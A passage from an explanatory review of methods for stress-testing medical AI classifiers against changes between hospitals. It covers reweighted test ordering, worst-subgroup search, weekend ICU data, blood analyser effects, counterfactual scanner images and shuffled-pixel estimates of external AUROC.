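E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + gδ + ½Hδ²

Here ℓ is the loss for one patient. If O is 1 for patients with a test and 0 for the rest, and p_Y is the original chance of a test for patients with disease status Y, then

g = E[cov(ℓ, O | Y)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, (O − p_Y)² | Y)].

The slope g is positive if, among patients with the same disease status, the model tends to do worse on those who have the test. The tester can estimate both quantities from the original patients without reweighting. The method needs only the model's loss on each patient, not the model itself, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product.

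In this example, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.252 − 0.024δ + 0.037δ². The table compares this estimate with the exact error rate.

| δ | Healthy patients with a test | Sick patients with a test | Approximate error | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 27% | 45% | 39% |
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 25% | 25% |
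| 1 | 50% | 88% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 35% | 31% |

If the permitted range is −2 to 2, the approximate curve peaks at −2, which is also the true worst case, but it overstates the damage there by about 6 percentage points. The curve also shows that ordering fewer tests does more harm than ordering more, which a tester who tried only an increase would have missed. Thams and colleagues found the same pattern with a different loss, cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

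With several numbers to adjust, δ becomes a vector, g a vector of slopes and H a matrix of curvatures. The tester maximises

E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½δᵀHδ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ λ,

where λ limits the total size of the change. Standard algorithms solve this problem quickly, even though the surface may have several peaks.

The researchers tried this on a classifier that infers a person's gender from generated pictures of faces, in which 31 numbers control features such as baldness and glasses. With λ = 2, their search found a change that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A search by reweighting found a less harmful change, which reduced accuracy to 88.9%. None of 400 random changes of the same size reduced accuracy as much as an example found by the new method.

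The approximation became unreliable for large changes. With λ = 10, it predicted an accuracy of 46.6% and reweighting estimated 62.5%, while the true accuracy was 64.8%. It is therefore sensible to find the most harmful change with the approximation, then measure its effect by reweighting. The test used a non-medical task and invented relationships between features, so it supports the mathematics but provides little evidence about hospitals.

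### The permitted range largely decides the answer

Thams and colleagues expect testers to adjust the limits together with clinicians. In their example, they let the tester change laboratory testing for everyone (δ₀) and make an additional change for sick patients (δ₁). They tightened the limits in three rounds.

| Permitted change | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any values of δ₀ and δ₁ | All healthy patients have the test and no sick patients do | 16% |
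| Any δ₀, but δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody has the test | 50% |
| Only δ₀, with the overall testing rate falling by at most 20 percentage points | Fewer tests for everyone | 69% |

A clinician would reject the first case, because hospitals don't reserve a test for people who don't need it. The second is also implausible for a hospital that has a laboratory. Only the third might happen, and in that case the model's score falls only from 75% to 69%.

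The same model could thus look disastrous or fairly safe depending on the limits. The same problem arises when choosing how much to blur an image, but here the limits refer to something hospitals can count. Thams and colleagues prove that each overall testing rate corresponds to exactly one value of δ₀. A tester who learns that the new hospital orders the test for 35% of patients can therefore calculate the matching δ₀ without knowing anyone's diagnosis. The tester would need diagnoses to find out whether the hospital also chooses its patients differently.

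Limits can also be too narrow. If the new hospital differs in a way the tester did not include, such as using a different assay, the classifier's real loss there could exceed the calculated worst case. The method requires the relevant variables to be in the data. It can model a change in how often patients with a certain feature appear, but it can't on its own model a change in how their images look.

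### Looking for the patients on whom the model does worst

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) describes an earlier method that needs no formula for the change. It searches the existing test data for the group of patients on whom the model performs worst. The tester divides the variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed (Z) and those whose distribution may change (W). To study test ordering, Z could be age, sex and disease status, and W could be whether the patient had the test.

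The tester also chooses the share of patients to keep, written 1 − α. The method estimates the model's expected loss μ(W,Z) for each combination of fixed and changeable variables. Within each kind of patient Z, it then keeps the share 1 − α with the highest expected loss. The average loss in the kept group is

R_α = max over h of E[h(W,Z) μ(W,Z)] / (1 − α), subject to E[h(W,Z) | Z] = 1 − α,

where h(W,Z) is the fraction of patients with those values whom the method keeps. The constraint ensures that the kept group has the same mix of ages, sexes and diagnoses as the full dataset. Without it, the search could simply pick out an age group that is hard to diagnose, and the result would reveal nothing about test ordering.

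Thams and colleagues use their laboratory example to show how this can go wrong. At the original hospital, 27% of healthy patients have the test and 27% of sick patients do not. If the tester keeps 20% of each group, these patients can fill the whole sample. The worst case is then a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, where the model's accuracy is 16%. Even if the tester keeps half of each group, 54% of the healthy patients have the test compared with 46% of the sick ones, so a test order has become a sign of health.

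Twenty per cent implies an absurd hospital here, although it sounds like a reasonable size for a subgroup. Testers can't see this from the percentage alone, but they can by looking at the kept patients. Testers who use this method should always report how often the kept patients had the test and how closely the test was associated with the disease.

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They trained the model on emergency department records from one hospital and evaluated it on 10,000 held-out patients. As they kept fewer of these patients, the model became less accurate, the share who had the laboratory test rose, and the correlation between the test and sepsis fell. They conclude that the model would do worse at a hospital that tests widely instead of selectively. Doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy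 only slightly.

They then checked the estimate at a second hospital in the same network, which had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. Keeping 39% of the first hospital's patients gave a group with the same 23% testing rate. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first, and its accuracy there was roughly equal to the estimated worst case for that group.

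This is encouraging because the researchers compared a simulated change in record-keeping with the change at a real hospital. But they made only one comparison, and the two hospitals they chose differed mainly in the routine under study. The method estimates a lower limit on accuracy, so accuracy at the real hospital could have been well above that limit without contradicting the method. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because only 2.1% of the patients at the first hospital had sepsis, and a program that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time.

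The same method can compare two products or check a product against current practice. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained a second sepsis model, designed to be stable when test ordering changes. It was significantly better than the standard model only when each was judged on its own worst 10% of patients or fewer. The standard model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use, even on the standard model's worst groups of every size.

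The estimates become less certain as the kept group shrinks, because the standard error grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − α). More fundamentally, both search methods can only change how often recorded events occur. Emergency department records therefore cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, which involves some events that never happen in an emergency department.

### Weekend care as a natural experiment

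A hospital's routines vary, so a tester can study a real change in how records are collected without gathering data elsewhere. A difference that nobody arranged for research is called a natural experiment. Jeanselme and colleagues compared weekday and weekend admissions to an intensive care unit in Boston. Staff and laboratories may be less available at weekends, and among patients who survived, those admitted at weekends had fewer tests.

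The researchers used the records of 31,692 adults to predict how long patients would survive after their first day in the unit, based on 21 laboratory tests from that day. This forecast depends on test ordering in the same way a diagnosis does. They counted admissions from 8 pm on Friday to 8 pm on Sunday as weekend admissions.

The researchers trained one model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, then tested both on the same held-out weekend patients. Weekend patients tend to have worse outcomes, so comparing one model's scores on weekday and weekend patients would have mixed the effect of that difference with the effect of training on weekday data. The researchers also reduced the weekday training group to the size of the weekend one, so that neither model had more data. The "transfer loss" is the absolute difference between the two models' C-indices. The C-index resembles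 AUROC and measures how well a model ranks patients by how soon they die.

The researchers compared seven ways of handling the timing of tests. Some ignored timing, and others gave the model the number of tests or the time between them. The researchers' own method, DeepJoint, also trained the network to predict which tests staff would order next and when. DeepJoint's transfer loss averaged 0.011 over the whole follow-up period, compared with 0.016 for a similar network that ignored timing and 0.017 for a model that used test counts.

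Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the timing of tests makes a model less transferable, contrary to the common advice to discard such information. The evidence is weak. The standard deviations of the losses are about 0.01, larger than the differences between most of the methods. The measure also ignores which model did better, so sampling error alone would make it positive even if weekday and weekend training were equally good. The largest loss of any method at any time point was only 0.033, so the finding that the change from weekdays to weekends did little harm is more secure.

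A hospital may see larger effects when it installs a model from elsewhere, because the weekday and weekend patients shared a building, laboratory and record system, and probably many of the same doctors. The comparison also doesn't isolate test ordering, since people who need intensive care on a Saturday may differ from those admitted on a Tuesday. Its advantage over an artificial change is that the missing tests, delays and mix of patients appeared together, as they do in practice. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest using the arrival of new doctors each July in the same way.

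### Analysers, delays and seasons in blood counts

Two hospitals' laboratories may report different results even when the hospitals order the same test at the same time. A full blood count measures the number, size and other properties of blood cells. *Dis-AE* (Kreuter, Tull and colleagues, 2023) examined three influences on this test that are unrelated to the classification tasks it studied: the analyser that processed the sample, the delay between drawing and measuring the blood, and the time of year.

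In 1,036,709 blood counts from Cambridge University Hospitals, results for red cell distribution width, which describes how much a patient's red cells vary in size, differed clearly between analysers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.42, which means that at some value, the share of samples below it differed by 42 percentage points between analysers. A classifier that used a fixed cut-off near that value would treat the two groups of samples very differently.

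Kreuter and colleagues based three artificial distortions on patterns they had seen in blood donors' samples. One is an affine change, which multiplies a measurement by a constant and adds another:

x′ = ax + b

For example, an analyser with a = 1.02 and b = 1 would turn a reading of 90 into 92.8. Other distortions, such as the effect of a delay, vary continuously. A sample can have several distortions at once, for instance if a blood tube waits for hours and then goes through an unusual analyser.

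To test how well a model copes with affine changes, researchers created a dataset in which each sample had one of five such changes. Most samples had one of two of these, which served as the training sources, and the other three were new to the model. A larger dataset, with 500,000 samples and 70 affine changes, let the researchers look for the point at which a method stops working.

Their method trains a network to classify samples while making it hard to tell from the network's internal representation which machine, delay or season a sample came from. They report that it generalised better than a standard network of the same size on both artificial and real data. On real blood counts, the tasks were to recognise characteristics such as sex and age group. They chose these tasks because the answers are clear rather than because a clinic needs them.

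The distortions imitate real laboratory effects, but the researchers applied them to computer-generated numbers, not blood counts. The tests can therefore show whether a method handles that form of distortion, but not how much accuracy a blood test classifier would lose on another analyser. A laboratory could better estimate such losses by running the same samples on two machines, or on one machine after different delays, and applying the measured differences to its existing test data.

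Routine records are a less reliable source for these measurements, because hospitals don't assign patients' samples to machines at random. Cambridge reserved one analyser for emergency cases, and Kreuter and colleagues excluded its samples. If a tester had compared that analyser with the others, part of the difference would have come from its patients being sicker, and a simulation based on that difference would have treated the effects of their illness as analyser error.

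## Generating images as another scanner would have taken them

Blurring or brightening an image imitates another scanner only crudely, and calculating the image from the machine's physics requires measurements that hospitals seldom keep. A third approach is to train a generative model on images from both scanners so that it learns the difference between them. The tester uses the model to produce a counterfactual image for each patient, a version of the image as the other scanner might have taken it, and runs the classifier on these versions. Stammel and colleagues call this counterfactual stress testing. They also compared the results with real images from the other scanner, which directly tests how well synthetic scanner changes match real ones.

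### Changing the scanner but keeping the patient

The tester first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. For mammograms, Stammel and colleagues use a single arrow from the scanner to the image. For chest X-rays, they add an arrow from the patient's recorded sex to the image and assume scanner and sex are unrelated. The model has to infer everything else about the patient, including any disease, from the image.

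Their generator is a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), a design that *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) adapted for this purpose. The encoder compresses an image x into a set of numbers z, called latent variables, at several levels of detail. The decoder rebuilds the image from z and the attributes a (here the scanner and, for X-rays, the sex). Training favours accurate reconstructions and penalises unnecessary information in z. Because the decoder already receives the scanner, there is little benefit to encoding it in z, which should therefore mostly describe the patient.

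Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, set out the calculation for a generator of the same type. For each pixel, the decoder gives an average value μ and a spread σ. The tester then takes three steps:

1. Infer z from the original image, along with the part of the image that the decoder fails to reproduce: ε = (x − μ(z,a)) / σ(z,a).
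2. Replace the old attributes a with new ones, a′.
3. Decode with the same z and ε: x̃ = μ(z,a′) + σ(z,a′)·ε.

Roschewitz and colleagues keep σ constant, which simplifies the result to

x̃ = x + μ(z,a′) − μ(z,a).

The new image is the original plus the difference between the decoder's reconstructions for the new and old scanners. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.50, and the decoder reconstructs it as 0.48 for the old scanner and 0.56 for the new one, its new brightness is 0.50 + (0.56 − 0.48) = 0.58. This method preserves fine anatomical detail that the decoder would otherwise smooth away. It probably also preserves some of the old scanner's grain, since any noise the decoder cannot reproduce stays in the new image.

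The last step is to run the classifier on the generated images, score it against the original diagnoses, and compare that score with its score on the original images.

Roschewitz and colleagues checked their generated images with a separate network trained to recognise scanners. It classified them as coming from the intended scanner 94% of the time for chest X-rays and 77% for mammograms. The generator also learned that one manufacturer's X-rays sometimes have text printed on them while Philips images do not, and it added or removed text to match the intended scanner. A classifier could use such text as a shortcut, which a stress test that only changes brightness would not reveal.

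### Comparison with real scanners

Stammel and colleagues used two public image collections. On PadChest, a set of chest X-rays, they trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on images from one manufacturer, either Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other. On EMBED, a set of mammograms, they trained classifiers to sort breasts into four categories of density, which matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour. The training images came from one scanner model, the Selenia Dimensions, and the test images came from three others.

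Training three network designs with three random seeds each produced 18 classifiers for the X-ray comparison, nine from each manufacturer's images. For mammograms, it produced nine classifiers, each tested on three scanners, for a total of 27 comparisons.

The researchers matched the real X-ray groups for age and the share with pneumonia, and the mammogram groups for density. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve and rises with prevalence. About 6.1% of the Philips test images showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% of the IDC ones, so the X-ray comparison would have been badly distorted without matching. Because of the matching, the results leave out any loss in performance that a change in prevalence would cause at a new hospital.

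For comparison, they also altered the original images with five simple perturbations (gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur), each at one fixed severity. The table shows the average error of each kind of test, meaning the gap between the change in performance under that test and the change on real images.

| New scanner | Counterfactual test | Five simple perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 to 0.045 |
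| X-rays, IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 (blur) to 0.086 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 to 0.040 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 to 0.019 |

The X-ray figures are differences in average precision and the mammogram figures are differences in AUROC, so the two sets are not comparable.

The counterfactual test was clearly better for Philips and Clearview. All the simple perturbations underestimated the drop in performance on Philips images. Unlike the simple perturbations, the generated images reproduced the improvement on IDC images, but the counterfactual test's average error on IDC was no smaller than blur's.

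On the Lorad scanner, the counterfactual test had the largest error of the six tests, although all the errors were tiny. The simple perturbations barely changed the mammogram classifiers' performance, so they predicted almost no loss, and their average error roughly equals the real loss. By this estimate, the loss on the Lorad scanner was only about 0.005, and any test that predicted no loss would have done well. The loss on the Senograph 2000D was about 0.04, and the counterfactual test's error of 0.031 suggests that it detected only about a quarter of that loss. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their test underestimated this drop. One possible reason is that about 90% of EMBED's images come from the Selenia Dimensions, so the generator had relatively few examples from the other scanners.

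The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple perturbations. A blur of fixed strength gives each mammogram classifier a single result, whichever of the three scanners it is supposed to represent, so it could not have shown that one scanner causes a bigger loss than another. The generator was trained on images from all three. A tester with those images could also have used them to choose a suitable brightness or blur for each scanner. Stammel and colleagues describe their perturbations as representative examples of common practice, not as an exhaustive set of ways to predict performance. The results show that an arbitrary blur is a poor substitute for a real scanner, but leave open how well a carefully adjusted blur would do.

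### How much the correlations mean

The study reports correlations between the change on generated images and the change on real ones. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of results that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement.

The researchers pooled results from different settings, such as the moves to Philips and to IDC. The last column below shows the τ that would result if a test ordered the settings perfectly but ranked the classifiers within each setting at random.

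| Change | Results pooled | Counterfactual test | Best simple perturbation | τ from the settings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, X-rays | 18 | r = 0.93, τ = 0.49 | r = 0.30, τ = 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Recorded sex, X-rays | 18 | r = 0.85, τ = 0.70 | r ≈ 0.47, τ ≤ 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Both, X-rays | 36 | r = 0.95, τ = 0.83 | r = 0.44, τ = 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 27 | r = 0.69, τ = 0.53 | lower | 0.69 |

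For X-ray scanners, nine classifiers lost performance and nine gained, and the counterfactual test predicted the direction correctly for all 18. It therefore correctly ordered every pair made up of one classifier that lost performance and one that gained. These are 81 of the 153 pairs, so τ would be 81/153, or 0.53, if the test had ordered half of the other 72 pairs correctly. The actual τ of 0.49 is slightly lower, which implies that the test ordered 33 of those 72 pairs correctly and 39 incorrectly.

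A high r can arise in the same way. Suppose nine classifiers lose 0.05 on average and nine others gain 0.05, on both generated and real images, with a random scatter of 0.015 around those averages. Even if the scatter on generated images is unrelated to the scatter on real ones, r will be about 0.92.

The X-ray scanner result is therefore good evidence that the test can distinguish a harmful scanner change from a harmless one, but only for one pair of manufacturers. It does not support using the test to choose which of several classifiers will perform best on a given new scanner. The test may be able to rank classifiers, but random error could have hidden this because the matched test groups contained only 121 Philips images and 153 IDC images with pneumonia.

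The evidence for ranking is better when the patient's sex changes. The τ of 0.70 is higher than the difference between the two settings alone could produce, and τ within settings must be at least 0.36. The test got the direction right in 83% of cases for these changes. Stammel and colleagues caution that changing the recorded sex alters everything in the images that correlates with sex, possibly including shortcuts as well as anatomy.

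For mammograms, the test predicted the direction of the change correctly in 26 of 27 cases (96%). The real changes were mostly losses, however, so a test that always predicted a loss would also have scored well. The researchers report all their correlations without p-values because the pooled results share network designs and test patients and so are not independent.

### A new scanner in a familiar hospital

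Neither collection allowed a test of a completely new site. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes images that radiologists at a single hospital near Alicante interpreted between 2009 and 2017, so the X-ray experiment tested a change of scanner within one hospital. The mammogram collection covers four hospitals, but all four belong to one institution, according to *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (Jeong, Vey and colleagues, 2022). They include two community hospitals, a large inner-city hospital and a private academic one, so patients may well differ between scanners, but the hospitals shared an archive and a reporting system.

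The generator also needs images from the target scanner. Stammel and colleagues trained theirs on images from every scanner they later tested, though not on images of the test patients. The training images did not need diagnoses, which helps because a hospital can usually export a few thousand X-rays much more easily than it can have experts confirm what each one shows. If a developer has no images from a hospital's scanner, the generator cannot imitate that scanner, because images from other scanners do not determine how its images will look.

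The generator could also learn differences between patients as if they were differences between scanners. Pneumonia was about three times as common in the Philips test images as in the IDC ones, and the generator received no diagnoses. If the training images had a similar imbalance, changing an image's scanner to Philips might add faint signs of illness along with the Philips contrast. The assumed graph treats the scanner as unrelated to the patient's condition, but hospitals often reserve particular machines for particular wards. This error could even make the generated images match real images from the other scanner more closely, because the patients differ in the same ways. The test would then measure the combined effect of scanner and case mix.

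Stammel and colleagues limit their claim to shifts represented in the generator's training data, "without implying accurate prediction of arbitrary unseen deployment conditions".

### Editing the disease and keeping the hospital

A tester can also remove the disease from an image while keeping the marks of the hospital that took it. If the classifier still gives a positive result, it must be relying on something other than the disease.

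In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) generate such images with a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from images and can then build a picture out of noise, guided by a text description. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays. To edit an existing X-ray, RadEdit adds noise to it, records what is needed to recover the original, and removes the noise under a new description, such as one of a normal chest. An "edit" mask marks the region where the description applies, and a "keep" mask marks regions that the program restores to the original at every step. Anything outside both masks may change slightly so that the edited region blends in.

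The masks are necessary because the generator also learns shortcuts. When the researchers used a method without masks to remove a collapsed lung from an image, it also tended to remove the chest drain, because the two usually appear together in the training images.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive X-rays from a Spanish collection and negative ones from a Boston hospital. It correctly classified 99.1% of test images from the same two sources. They then used RadEdit to remove the signs of COVID-19 from Spanish images without changing anything outside the affected areas. The classifier's accuracy on 2,774 of these edited images was 5.5%, because it still reported COVID-19 in almost all of them. It had learned to recognise the Spanish source, probably from clues such as the left and right markers.

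Faults in the editing could have caused the same result, so the researchers ran a control. They trained a second classifier on positive and negative X-rays that all came from the Spanish collection, so it could not use the source to tell them apart. Its accuracy was 74.4% on the original test images and 76.0% on the edited ones. If the edits had left obvious signs of disease or strange artefacts, this classifier should have done much worse on the edited images.

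The drop from 99.1% to 5.5% is strong evidence that the classifier relies on a shortcut, but it is a poor predictor of its performance at a new hospital. Every edited image contained the Spanish clues and no disease, which is the worst possible combination for this classifier. Images from a third hospital might contain neither set of clues, and the classifier could make quite different errors there.

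Editing is especially useful for combinations that are rare in real data. In a collection for detecting collapsed lungs, the test set had only 16 images that showed a chest drain but no collapsed lung. Pérez-García and colleagues generated more than 600 such images. A classifier with 93.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set classified only 17.9% of the generated images correctly, while one trained to outline both the collapsed lung and the drain classified 81.7% correctly. Zech and colleagues had warned that classifiers can use the drain as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, and external validation can miss this.

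RadEdit can only check for shortcuts that the tester already suspects. Pérez-García and colleagues also warn that a drop in performance on edited images doesn't necessarily indicate what would happen in practice, because the edits may be poor.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, 2026) used generated images to measure how strong a shortcut is. They trained ten classifiers for fluid around the lungs on data with progressively stronger links between the diagnosis and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. They then generated a version of each test image with the beam entering from the opposite side. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no link to 47% with the strongest. The classifiers' AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so AUROC gave little indication of the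 problem.

### Does the edit change anything else?

A counterfactual stress test is valid only if the generator changes the intended attribute without changing the diagnosis. Researchers usually check three properties, which *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) defines. Composition means regenerating an image with its attributes unchanged returns the original. Reversibility means changing the scanner and then changing it back also returns the original. Effectiveness means a separate classifier detects the new attribute in the generated image.

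Stammel and colleagues chose an HVAE partly because it had done best on such checks in an earlier benchmark, but Xing and colleagues found serious side effects in a generator of this type. Xing and colleagues changed the direction of the beam and used separate classifiers to check for other changes. The direction was as intended in 97.6% of the HVAE's images, but the patient's apparent sex matched the original in only 73.4%, compared with 94.8% for their own newer model. The presence or absence of fluid around the lungs matched in 70.6% of the HVAE's images and 72.6% of the newer model's. Some of these mismatches must be errors by the checking classifiers. But if even half were real, about one image in seven would have the wrong label for fluid, and a stress test would count some correct answers as mistakes. The HVAE's side effects could be smaller when the scanner is changed, which Xing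 and colleagues did not do in this comparison.

An edited image can also look realistic but no longer look like the same patient. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) used three methods to edit cross-sectional scans of the retina to show a different stage of an eye disease. All three produced realistic images and made the requested change about equally well. Four clinically trained readers then judged whether pairs of scans came from the same eye. With two of the methods, they did about as well as on pairs of real scans. With the third, at the settings that gave the best realism and editing success, they more often thought that the original and edited scans showed different eyes. The problem may be less severe in chest X-rays, where the ribs, heart and lungs make a patient easier to recognise.

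Text-guided models have similar faults. *RoentMod* (2025), a program for editing chest X-rays, often produced enlarged hearts whatever the user had asked for. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tested a general-purpose image generator on several kinds of medical image, for uses that included stress testing. The images had to be carefully selected to be useful, and clinicians could correct implausible ones over several rounds of editing. The study recommends checking that an image makes physiological sense as well as that it looks real.

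Some indirect evidence suggests that generated scanner changes resemble real ones. Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks to treat an X-ray and its counterfactual from another scanner as equivalent. On one outside collection, this raised the AUROC for pneumonia by 1 to 3.5 percentage points when they kept the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The benefit generally shrank with more labelled training images. Learning to ignore the generated differences would hardly have helped on outside images if those differences had been unrelated to real ones.

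Passing all three of the usual checks does not prove that an image is right. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) reports large improvements on all three for chest X-rays, but adds that this "does not imply causal validity". Nobody knows what the correct counterfactual looks like. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, therefore began with coloured pictures of handwritten digits, for which they had written the causal rules themselves. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, built artificial medical datasets with known answers for the same reason.

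Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish a causal edit, which changes everything the edited variable influences, from a deterministic edit, which holds all other variables fixed. In the graph that Stammel and colleagues assume, the scanner influences only the image, so the two edits are identical. Using a causal edit therefore gives no extra protection if the graph is wrong, for instance because sicker patients go to a particular machine.

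Pathologists can check a generated image against a real one, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on a second machine. *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 small regions of tissue from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. A tester could generate the second scanner's version of a region and compare it with the real one, or run the classifier on all five real scans. Repeating every chest X-ray or mammogram on another machine would expose patients to extra radiation, so testers mostly have to compare those images across different patients, as Stammel and colleagues did.

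## Estimating accuracy elsewhere from one hospital's own data

A counterfactual stress test needs images from the new hospital's scanner, and many developers have no data from another site. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the external AUROC from the training hospital's data alone. Other methods need some data from the new site, such as published averages for its patients or a set of its images, but no confirmed diagnoses for individual patients.

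### Training a second model on shuffled data

Doctors read an X-ray by looking at the shapes in it and where they are. Ong Ly and colleagues assume that these shapes and their positions carry the signs of disease that hold at every hospital, while the overall mix of light and dark pixels mostly reflects the scanner and its settings. They therefore destroy the shapes in the images and check how well a model can still predict the diagnosis.

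The tester randomly shuffles the pixels of each X-ray, which leaves an image that no radiologist could read. For a heart tracing (ECG), the tester shuffles the time points within each lead, and for a written record, the words and the letters within each word. Each pass through the training data uses a new random order. Shuffling preserves only the histogram, which records how many pixels have each brightness or how often each letter occurs. The tester trains a model of the same design on the shuffled data and measures its AUROC on shuffled test data.

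If the histogram says nothing about the diagnosis, this AUROC will be about 0.5. Ong Ly and colleagues attribute anything above that to shortcuts and subtract it from the ordinary internal result:

estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

Their classifier for five findings on chest X-rays had an internal AUROC of 0.85 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The shuffled version had an AUROC of 0.63, so the estimate is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72. On X-rays from Stanford, the classifier's actual AUROC was 0.73. The formula was much less accurate for an ECG classifier with an internal AUROC of 0.90 and a shuffled AUROC of 0.88. The estimate was 0.52, barely above chance, but the classifier's actual AUROC was 0.70 on ECGs from a hospital in Russia.

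The formula uses no information about the new hospital, so it gives the same estimate for every hospital. It can predict an improvement only if the shuffled model does worse than chance.

### Eleven comparisons with outside data

The full experiment used 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, ECGs, lung sounds and hospital discharge summaries from 207,487 patients. The estimates below are the published ones, and some differ slightly from those calculated with the rounded figures.

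| Training data | Outside data | Internal AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimate | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Boston | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| X-rays, Boston | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| X-rays, Stanford | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| X-rays, Stanford | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| X-rays, Boston and Stanford | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
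| X-rays, Boston and NIH | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public collection | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT, Toronto diagnostic scans | Toronto radiotherapy scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs, public collection | Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds, public collection | Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, Boston | Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

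On average, the internal AUROC was 0.20 higher than the external AUROC, while the corrected estimate was 0.04 lower. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the second average, but the mean absolute error of the corrected estimates was only slightly larger, at about 0.05.

The correction helped in eight of the eleven comparisons. For the classifier trained on Stanford's X-rays, the uncorrected score was closer both times. It was too high by 0.02 and 0.03, while the corrected estimate was too low by 0.05 and 0.04. For the classifier trained on Boston and Stanford together, the uncorrected score and the corrected estimate were both wrong by 0.05.

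The method probably looks better on these datasets than it would on others, because most of the classifiers lost an unusual amount of performance. Seven of the eleven external results were at least 0.10 below the internal ones, compared with 24% of the algorithms in the review by Yu and colleagues. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of a different kind of model, found an average loss of only 0.037, although individual results ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. Because the formula nearly always subtracts something, it will tend to overcorrect when a classifier transfers well, as it did for Stanford.

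Guessing an external AUROC of 0.70 every time would have given an average error of 0.056, hardly worse than the formula's 0.046. However, that guess benefits from hindsight and cannot distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. The formula's estimates rose with the external results (r ≈ 0.7), whereas the internal AUROCs, if anything, fell as the external ones rose (r ≈ −0.3).

Some of the close matches are weak evidence. The lung sound classifier learned from only 35 normal recordings and 831 abnormal ones, and the 95% confidence interval for its external AUROC runs from 0.38 to 0.81. The outside CT scans came from the radiotherapy department of a hospital that had also supplied training scans, though the department used its own scanners.

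The table also suggests that pooling two hospitals' data does not remove shortcuts. Adding NIH images to the Boston ones raised the shuffled AUROC from 0.63 to 0.68 and lowered the AUROC at Stanford from 0.73 to 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues think the network may first recognise which hospital an image came from and then apply that hospital's shortcuts, which fits what Zech and colleagues found with pneumonia.

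### What the shuffled score may be measuring instead

The histogram can contain real information about disease. Thickened heart muscle, one of the two diagnoses in the ECG comparison, often produces higher voltages, and shuffling a tracing preserves its voltages. On X-rays, obesity changes the balance of light and dark and is also a risk factor for an enlarged heart. If these relationships also hold at other hospitals, subtracting their contribution makes the estimate too low.

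Ong Ly and colleagues checked for this by testing the shuffled models on shuffled data from the outside sites. The average AUROC was 0.52, so most of what these models had learned was useless elsewhere, which is the best support for the paper's main assumption. The exception was the ECG model, at 0.60. Some of its above-chance performance could come from a shared shortcut, since both ECG collections came from one manufacturer's machines. Subtracting only the part that failed to transfer would give 0.90 − 0.88 + 0.60 = 0.62, which is closer to the real 0.70 but still too low.

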